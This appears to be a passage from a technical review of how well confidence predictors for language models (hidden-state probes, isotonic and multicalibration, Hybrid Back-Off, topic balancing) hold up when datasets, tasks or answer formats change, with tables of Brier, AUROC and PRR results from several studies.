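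Labels from the new dataset can make confidence numbers much more accurate. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it could answer each SimpleQA question and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence, a variant of P(True). The Brier score, measured against the model's accuracy over 100 attempts at each question, was 0.601. Isotonic regression fitted on other SimpleQA questions cut it to 0.028. However, Qwen is right only 3% of the time on this dataset, and always stating 3% would give a Brier score of at most 0.030, so the improvement may reflect little more than Qwen's low overall accuracy. On GSM8K, where the model's high confidence was mostly justified, the score improved only slightly, from 0.048 to 0.039.

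Yang and colleagues had between 348 and 12,000 labelled questions for each dataset. Isotonic regression improved this confidence score even on the smallest dataset, the difficult science exam GPQA, where the Brier score fell from 0.342 to 0.124. A hundred labels seem to be enough for a rough Platt scaling, and a few hundred may be enough for isotonic regression, but the published results don't establish a firm minimum for either. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, recalibrating with new labels helped only when the base rate had changed and otherwise made accuracy slightly worse. A user may not know in advance whether the base rate has changed.

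### Calibrating within groups of questions

Good calibration over a whole dataset can hide large errors in single subjects, because overconfidence in one subject cancels underconfidence in another. In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured the calibration of LLaMA-65B's own answer probabilities on MMLU. The expected calibration error (ECE) was lower for the whole exam than for most single subjects. Small samples inflate the ECE of single subjects, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern in XNLI, which has more data per group.

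Li and colleagues' remedy requires no graded answers from the new data. A second model, LLaMA-7B, takes 20 questions from the new set as input and predicts how accurate the first model will be above each of ten confidence levels. To train it, they built 20,000 artificial sets by mixing subjects from graded data in different proportions, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and computed the true accuracies for each. For PaLM2-Large, a Google model, this lowered the calibration error on MMLU mixtures by 16% compared with temperature scaling. The method also helped choose a confidence cut-off above which 90% of answers should be right. The chosen cut-off met this target in 85% of the mixtures, compared with 64% for a cut-off based on the pooled data, but kept 80% of the right answers instead of 88%.

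This method deliberately uses topic recognition. The second model identifies the topic of the questions and adjusts the confidence to match the first model's past accuracy on such questions. It can therefore handle a new mix of familiar subjects, but it cannot detect that the first model has become worse at one of them. The MMLU mixtures contained no new subjects, but Li and colleagues also tested the method on XNLI groups kept out of training and report that it still worked well.

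Multicalibration does use graded answers, and it requires the scores to be accurate within every group on a list. The groups may overlap. For a group g, one compares each score v with the accuracy of the answers in g that received that score:

error in g = Σ P(score = v | g) × (v − accuracy in g at score v)²,

where the sum runs over all scores v. The usual algorithm finds the combination of group and score that contributes most to the overall squared error, replaces the score there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until the error is small in every group. Each replacement lowers the Brier score on the data used for fitting.

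A predictor that is calibrated within each topic stays calibrated when only the mix of topics changes. Even a predictor that tracks only the topic can be calibrated in this way, so this calibration doesn't show that a predictor uses anything beyond the topic.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, added groups based on how the model reasoned. Another language model labels each reasoning trace by features such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. In one example, answers about computer security with scores between 0.7 and 0.8 after calibration by topic had an average score of 0.76, close to their accuracy of 0.75. But accuracy was only 50% when the trace included several plausible answers, and 91% for the rest.

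Fedorova and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA. Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration error within topics stayed similar. Using only the reasoning groups also improved calibration within topics, compared with calibrating over all answers at once. They take this as a sign that the remaining errors depend more on how the model reasoned than on what the question was about. If so, calibration based on reasoning groups might carry over to new subjects better than calibration based on topics, but testing this would require datasets not used in the fitting.

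## Which training choices make a predictor transfer better?

The training choices that matter most under distribution shift are the probe's input and who grades its training answers, and in-distribution tests show little of their effect. Stacey and colleagues varied one choice at a time on a smaller version of ProbeDrift, with SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA as test sets. The next table gives PRRs for SAPLMA networks, averaged over Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. "Other task" means that the probe was trained on several datasets from a different task.

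### Layers and tokens

| What the probe reads | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, averaged over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, averaged over the answer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Middle layer, one random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Middle-layer probes score only 0.06 higher than last-layer probes in-distribution, but 0.30 higher after a change of task. A likely reason is that the last layer's hidden states are used to choose the next token, so they depend more on the form of the answer, which differs greatly between a two-word answer and a summary. Single runs exaggerate how badly last-layer probes do. With Llama on SciQ, the last-layer probe trained on summaries scored −0.33 in the main run but averaged −0.02 over five runs. The middle-layer probe averaged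 0.29 over five runs, which is still much higher.

The pattern mostly held when Stacey and colleagues repeated the test on six models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. After a change of task, the average PRR was 0.20 at both the middle layer and four layers after it, 0.08 twelve layers before the middle, and 0.05 at the last layer. Qwen-2.5-3B was an exception, as its best layer was eight layers after the middle. That layer was also its best in-distribution, so a user could have found it without any data from the new task.

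Averaging over the answer's tokens also has a benefit that in-distribution scores barely show. Across the six models, a probe on the answer's last token scored 0.57 in-distribution, compared with 0.59 for averaging, and both scored 0.27 in the leave-one-out condition. After a change of task, the last-token probe scored 0.08 and averaging scored 0.20.

A probe on the last token before the answer also loses most of its predictive value on another task. The hidden state at that token can contain the topic and whether the model has stored the fact, but nothing about the answer the model then writes. The loss therefore fits a probe that relies on information about the question. But the prompt for a summary also differs from the prompt for a question, so the topic may have little to do with the loss.

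### Who grades the training answers?

Stacey and colleagues trained probes on grades from either AlignScore or GPT-5, then graded the test answers with each. These figures are for Llama only, and the short answers come from SciQ and TriviaQA.

| Test answers | Training grader | Test grader | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
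| Short | GPT-5 | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Short | AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Short | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| PubMedQA | AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| PubMedQA | AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Training on GPT-5's labels helps slightly under shift for short answers, even when AlignScore grades the test answers. For PubMedQA's longer answers, it helps a lot when GPT-5 also grades the test answers, but leaves the probe near or below chance when AlignScore does. The 0.46 after a change of task is the most encouraging result for long answers in ProbeDrift, but it comes from one model and one dataset. These scores don't show whether the probe learned something about correctness that AlignScore doesn't capture or learned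 GPT-5's grading biases.

Srey and colleagues graded the test answers with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite throughout and varied only the training labels. Training on Gemini's labels gave the highest AUROCs. Part of that advantage must come from using the same grader for training and testing, but Gemini's labels were also more accurate. On 100 SciQ answers, Gemini's labels matched a person's 94% of the time, compared with 60% for AlignScore's.

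When Stacey and colleagues checked AlignScore by hand on SciQ, it did about as well as GPT-5. They tested whether it gave the better of two answers a higher score, whereas Srey and colleagues' check counted every score of at least 0.5 as right. A grader can rank answers well and still produce poor labels if the cut-off is in the wrong place. Training on the raw grades, as Stacey and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

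The prompt that produces the training answers matters too. On two multiple-choice datasets, Srey and colleagues found that probes generally did worst when the model wrote one sentence of reasoning before its answer. Probes did somewhat better with longer reasoning, but asking for the answer alone was the most dependable choice. Gemma on competition mathematics was an exception, because reasoning improved both its answers and the probe.

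### Where the two large studies disagree

Srey and colleagues compared a linear probe with two larger classifiers, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and a small convolutional network, and found that the larger ones generally transfer worse. Stacey and colleagues warn that linear probes can be substantially less robust than the others, but their scores, again averaged over Llama and Gemma, show that this depends on how the linear probe is fitted.

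| Classifier on the middle layer | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, three hidden layers | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA with a fourth hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Transformer with two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact, with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

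A linear probe trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, does as well as SAPLMA on another task. A linear probe whose weights are solved for exactly does much worse, probably because it overfits. As with the medical probes, there are fewer training answers than numbers in each hidden state. Srey and colleagues trained all their probes by gradient descent and stopped early, so the two studies hardly conflict about linear probes.

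The studies by Srey and colleagues and by Stacey and colleagues still differ somewhat on larger classifiers, which hurt transfer in one study and made little difference in the other. Srey and colleagues trained on about 800 answers per dataset, less than half as many as Stacey and colleagues, and a larger network can more easily overfit a small set. Mishra and colleagues, who also had 800 training items, found that a hidden layer of 128 units raised AUROC by 0.037 on average across four models and four writing styles, though most of the differences were within statistical error. On clinical notes, the hardest style, an even simpler probe trained on textbook prose beat the usual linear probe by 0.070 AUROC on average. This probe scores an item by how far its hidden state lies along the line from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of right ones.

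The studies also seem to disagree about which signals to use. Srey and colleagues recommend compact summaries, such as internal variance and the ten highest token probabilities, over raw hidden states when the answer format changes. Their averages for Qwen3-8B only partly support this. The best raw hidden state had an AUROC of 0.64. Internal variance beat it, and so did one of internal variance's three inputs alone, a measure of how the hidden states spread across layers, which scored 0.66. But the ten highest token probabilities scored 0.59, and a probe on token entropy scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

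Stacey and colleagues also found that a SAPLMA network trained only on token probabilities did poorly on another task, with a PRR of −0.30. Such probes transferred badly in all of these studies, even though MSP, which uses the same kind of information without training, is the best score for short answers in ProbeDrift.

The reason may be that MSP always assigns higher confidence to more probable outputs, whereas a trained probe can learn the reverse, as happened with some of Srey and colleagues' single-number signals. With Llama, MSP scored −0.13 on XSum, so more probable summaries tended to get lower grades. A probe trained on those summaries could apply that pattern to short answers.

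It is still unclear whether internal variance transfers better than the best raw hidden state. Srey and colleagues used the last layer, the average of all layers, or all layers joined together, but never a middle layer alone. Stacey and colleagues tested the middle layer but not internal variance. The largest shift in one study is between summaries and questions, while in the other it is only between answer formats. The metrics are less likely to explain the disagreement, because AUROC and PRR both depend only on how a score ranks the answers.

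Predictors that use individual neurons as their signal also transfer poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested neurons whose activity predicts false answers, training on each of six domains and testing on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

### Falling back on the model's own probability

Hybrid Back-Off, which shifts weight from the probe to MSP on unfamiliar answers, starts by measuring how far an answer's hidden state h lies from the training answers. It uses the Mahalanobis distance

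D = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of the training hidden states and Σ is their covariance. Dividing by the covariance makes a step count for more in directions where the training answers vary little.

Next, it ranks D among the distances of the N training answers. If D is in position r, then R = r / (N + 1), which is near 0 for the most familiar answers and near 1 for the most unusual. The weight on MSP is

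w = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and w = 1 otherwise,

and the final score is

w × (rank by MSP) + (1 − w) × (rank by the probe),

with both ranks scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose R is 0.2, MSP places the answer at 0.4 and the probe places it at 0.9. Then w is 0.7, and the score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55.

The probe has little influence even on familiar data. New answers from the training dataset should have values of R spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them use MSP alone, and the probe's average weight is one eighth. Adding the probe still raised Llama's in-distribution score on short answers well above MSP's, so the probe must detect some errors that MSP misses.

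| Hybrid Back-Off | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short answers | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, short answers | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama, long answers | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Gemma, long answers | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

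On short answers, the method equals MSP in the three columns on the right. In the leave-one-out condition, it beats MSP with Llama but scores 0.03 below it with Gemma. Stacey and colleagues used SciQ to choose between two versions of the method. Without SciQ, Llama's leave-one-out score is 0.59, only 0.02 above MSP.

For long answers, MSP is no better than chance, so falling back on it lowers performance. In-distribution, the middle-layer probe alone scored 0.32 with both models, while the hybrid scored 0.20 with one and 0.03 with the other.

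The method also needs the whole test set at once, because it combines ranks instead of raw scores. A system that handles one question at a time would have to rank each new answer against a stored collection of earlier ones. The result is a rank, not a probability, so it would still need calibration before anyone could read it as a confidence.

### More data and more varied data

More training answers of the same kind help only slightly. When Stacey and colleagues quadrupled the training set, the middle-layer probe on Llama went from 0.59 to 0.62 in-distribution, from 0.36 to 0.40 in the leave-one-out condition, and from 0.30 to 0.32 on another task. Doubling the training set had lowered the result on that other task to 0.17, so the rise from 0.30 to 0.32 is well within the noise. Srey and colleagues found that most of the in-distribution benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labelled answers.

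There is more evidence for training on varied datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA failed on other data, so it trained a single probe on many datasets from different tasks. About 800 examples from each dataset were enough. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) describes the resulting transfer as decent, but notes the resources needed to collect so many datasets. It proposes adding task-independent features to the hidden states.

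The benefit of training on more varied data depends on which data is added. Yang and colleagues trained probes on TriviaQA, on GSM8K, and on both together. The mixed probe often had the best or second-best Brier score on related datasets such as SimpleQA and MATH. On MMLU and GPQA, which are less like either training set, a probe trained on a single dataset sometimes did better. In ProbeDrift, training on three sets of summaries instead of one helped the middle-layer probe slightly on short answers but made Llama's last-layer probe much worse.

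Mixing writing styles gives a clearer gain on styles that are in the mixture. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on equal shares of their four styles. Compared with training on textbook prose alone, this raised AUROC on the other three styles by 0.061 on average, and by more than 0.12 on clinical notes for two of the models. AUROC on textbook prose fell by at most 0.03. But the training data included all four styles, so the test doesn't show whether the probe would work on a fifth. The probe was also no better overall than those trained on a single style. Its AUROC averaged 0.729 over the four styles, compared with 0.725 to 0.755 for the single-style probes.

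### Artificial uncertainty

A strong model may answer nearly every available training question correctly, which leaves few errors for a probe to learn from. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) proposes damaging a copy of the model so that it makes mistakes on easy questions. They train a linear probe on the copy's hidden states to predict whether its answers are correct, then apply the probe to the original model.

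They damage the copy in one of two ways. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations in the attention layers to zero. Unlearning trains the copy in reverse on questions from SciQ, which makes the known answers less likely. Both changes must be mild because the probe only works if the copy's hidden states still resemble the original's. To set the amount of damage without using hard questions, they choose the level that makes the probe's scores vary most on easy questions.

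The training set had 1,000 easy questions from SciQ and CommonsenseQA, and the test sets were GPQA and the science and technology subjects of MMLU-Pro. The table gives results for probes that read the hidden state after the answer. "Ordinary" probes were trained on the undamaged model.

| Test set and model | Brier, ordinary | Brier, dropout | Brier, unlearning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, unlearning |
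|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.494 | 0.227 | 0.320 | 0.685 | 0.624 | 0.532 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 0.396 | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.591 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| GPQA, Gemma-3-12B | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.330 | 0.486 | 0.529 | 0.417 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.423 | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.631 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 0.265 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.683 | 0.655 | 0.719 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.269 | 0.732 | 0.694 | 0.676 |

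The Brier score improves in every row with both methods, but AUROC falls in five of the six rows with each. Training with the damaged copy makes the probe less confident. This improves the Brier score because the ordinary probe was far too confident on hard questions, but it doesn't make the probe better at identifying wrong answers. Hager and colleagues compare the effect to recalibration without calibration data.

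The corrected numbers on GPQA are still poor. Giving each model's true accuracy as the confidence for every answer would produce Brier scores of 0.19, 0.25 and 0.22, better than any of the probes, although a user without labels wouldn't know that accuracy. On ARC-Easy, a set of easy school science questions, dropout worsened the Brier score in five of six comparisons, while unlearning mostly matched the ordinary probe or slightly improved on it.

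Unlearning could create a topic shortcut, because it targets the science questions in SciQ but not the common-sense questions. A probe could then learn to assign lower confidence to science questions in general, which would improve calibration on hard science tests without improving the ranking. The ARC-Easy results suggest this is not the main explanation, since those are also science questions and the unlearning probes stayed well calibrated on them, with ECEs from 0.01 to 0.10.

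### Removing topic or balancing it

The most direct remedy for the topic shortcut would be to weight the training data so that topic doesn't predict correctness. If a model gets 80 chemistry questions right and 20 wrong, weighting each right answer by 0.625 and each wrong one by 2.5 makes both groups count as 50. If every subject is balanced this way, a classifier that recognises only the subject can do no better than output 0.5 for every question. In-distribution scores would probably fall, because subject averages help there. Training would also be noisier, because the 20 wrong chemistry answers would carry half the weight for their subject.

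No published experiment appears to compare a confidence predictor trained on balanced data with an otherwise identical unbalanced one on new datasets. Nor does any appear to make the same comparison for removing topic information from the hidden states. Mishra and colleagues' probe lost only 0.03 on new medical specialties after training on balanced pairs, but they trained no unbalanced probe for comparison. Balancing within each question would be stricter, and Bulut found that probes trained on pooled attempts sometimes ranked attempts at a single problem no better than chance.

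Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this question in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. They sampled up to 32 answers to each of 20,000 TriviaQA questions from three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a small neural network to predict whether that word was the correct verdict. Right and wrong answers appear equally often with each word, so the question and answer alone don't predict the label. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes to predict correctness from the last token of the answer.

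| Model | Training labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | True/False verdict | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | True/False verdict | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | True/False verdict | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

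The new labels gave a higher AUROC in five of the six tests on new datasets, even though they gave a lower score on TriviaQA with Gemma and Llama. This is consistent with the ordinary probes having learned shortcuts specific to TriviaQA. But the two sets of probes also read different tokens, which Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge could explain some of the difference.

More importantly, their design doesn't remove the topic shortcut. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 chemistry questions and 20 of 100 history questions, and every answer appears once with "True" and once with "False". The data are then balanced by their definition, but a classifier that uses only the topic can still learn that "True" usually fits after a chemistry answer and "False" after a history answer. This classifier would be correct 80% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80. Sampling many answers per question reduces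 this advantage where a question has both right and wrong answers, but doesn't eliminate it.

Bhandari and colleagues' neural networks beat linear probes in five of six transfer tests, but this may be weak evidence about ordinary correctness labels. Their label depends on a combination of the answer's correctness and the added word, which a linear probe can't compute unless the language model has already done so. Bhandari and colleagues also had at least 643,000 training examples per model, several hundred times as many as Stacey and colleagues.

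Compressing a model's hidden state can seem nearly harmless on one new dataset but remove most of what a probe needs on another. In the same study, reducing Gemma's hidden state from 2,304 numbers to 32 lowered AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.71 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.71 on HaluEval, but from 0.65 to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects.

LEACE could be used to remove the topic of a question from a model's hidden states. It changes the states so that a linear classifier can no longer predict a chosen label from them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used it to erase the distinction between true and false statements in one domain. Probes trained afterwards fell to chance in that domain, while probes trained and tested within any other domain did as well as before. Erasing topic this way would cover only topics labelled in advance, and a neural network might still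 recover the topic. It could also remove useful information, such as whether a name is well known, if that information lies in the same directions.

Outside confidence prediction, *CG-Probes* (2026) controls for topic when grading patients' questions to a medical system. It pairs questions on the same topic that deserve different grades, and puts each cluster of topics in only one of the training, validation and test sets. Confidence predictors could use the same pairing on any topic where a model gets some answers right and others wrong.
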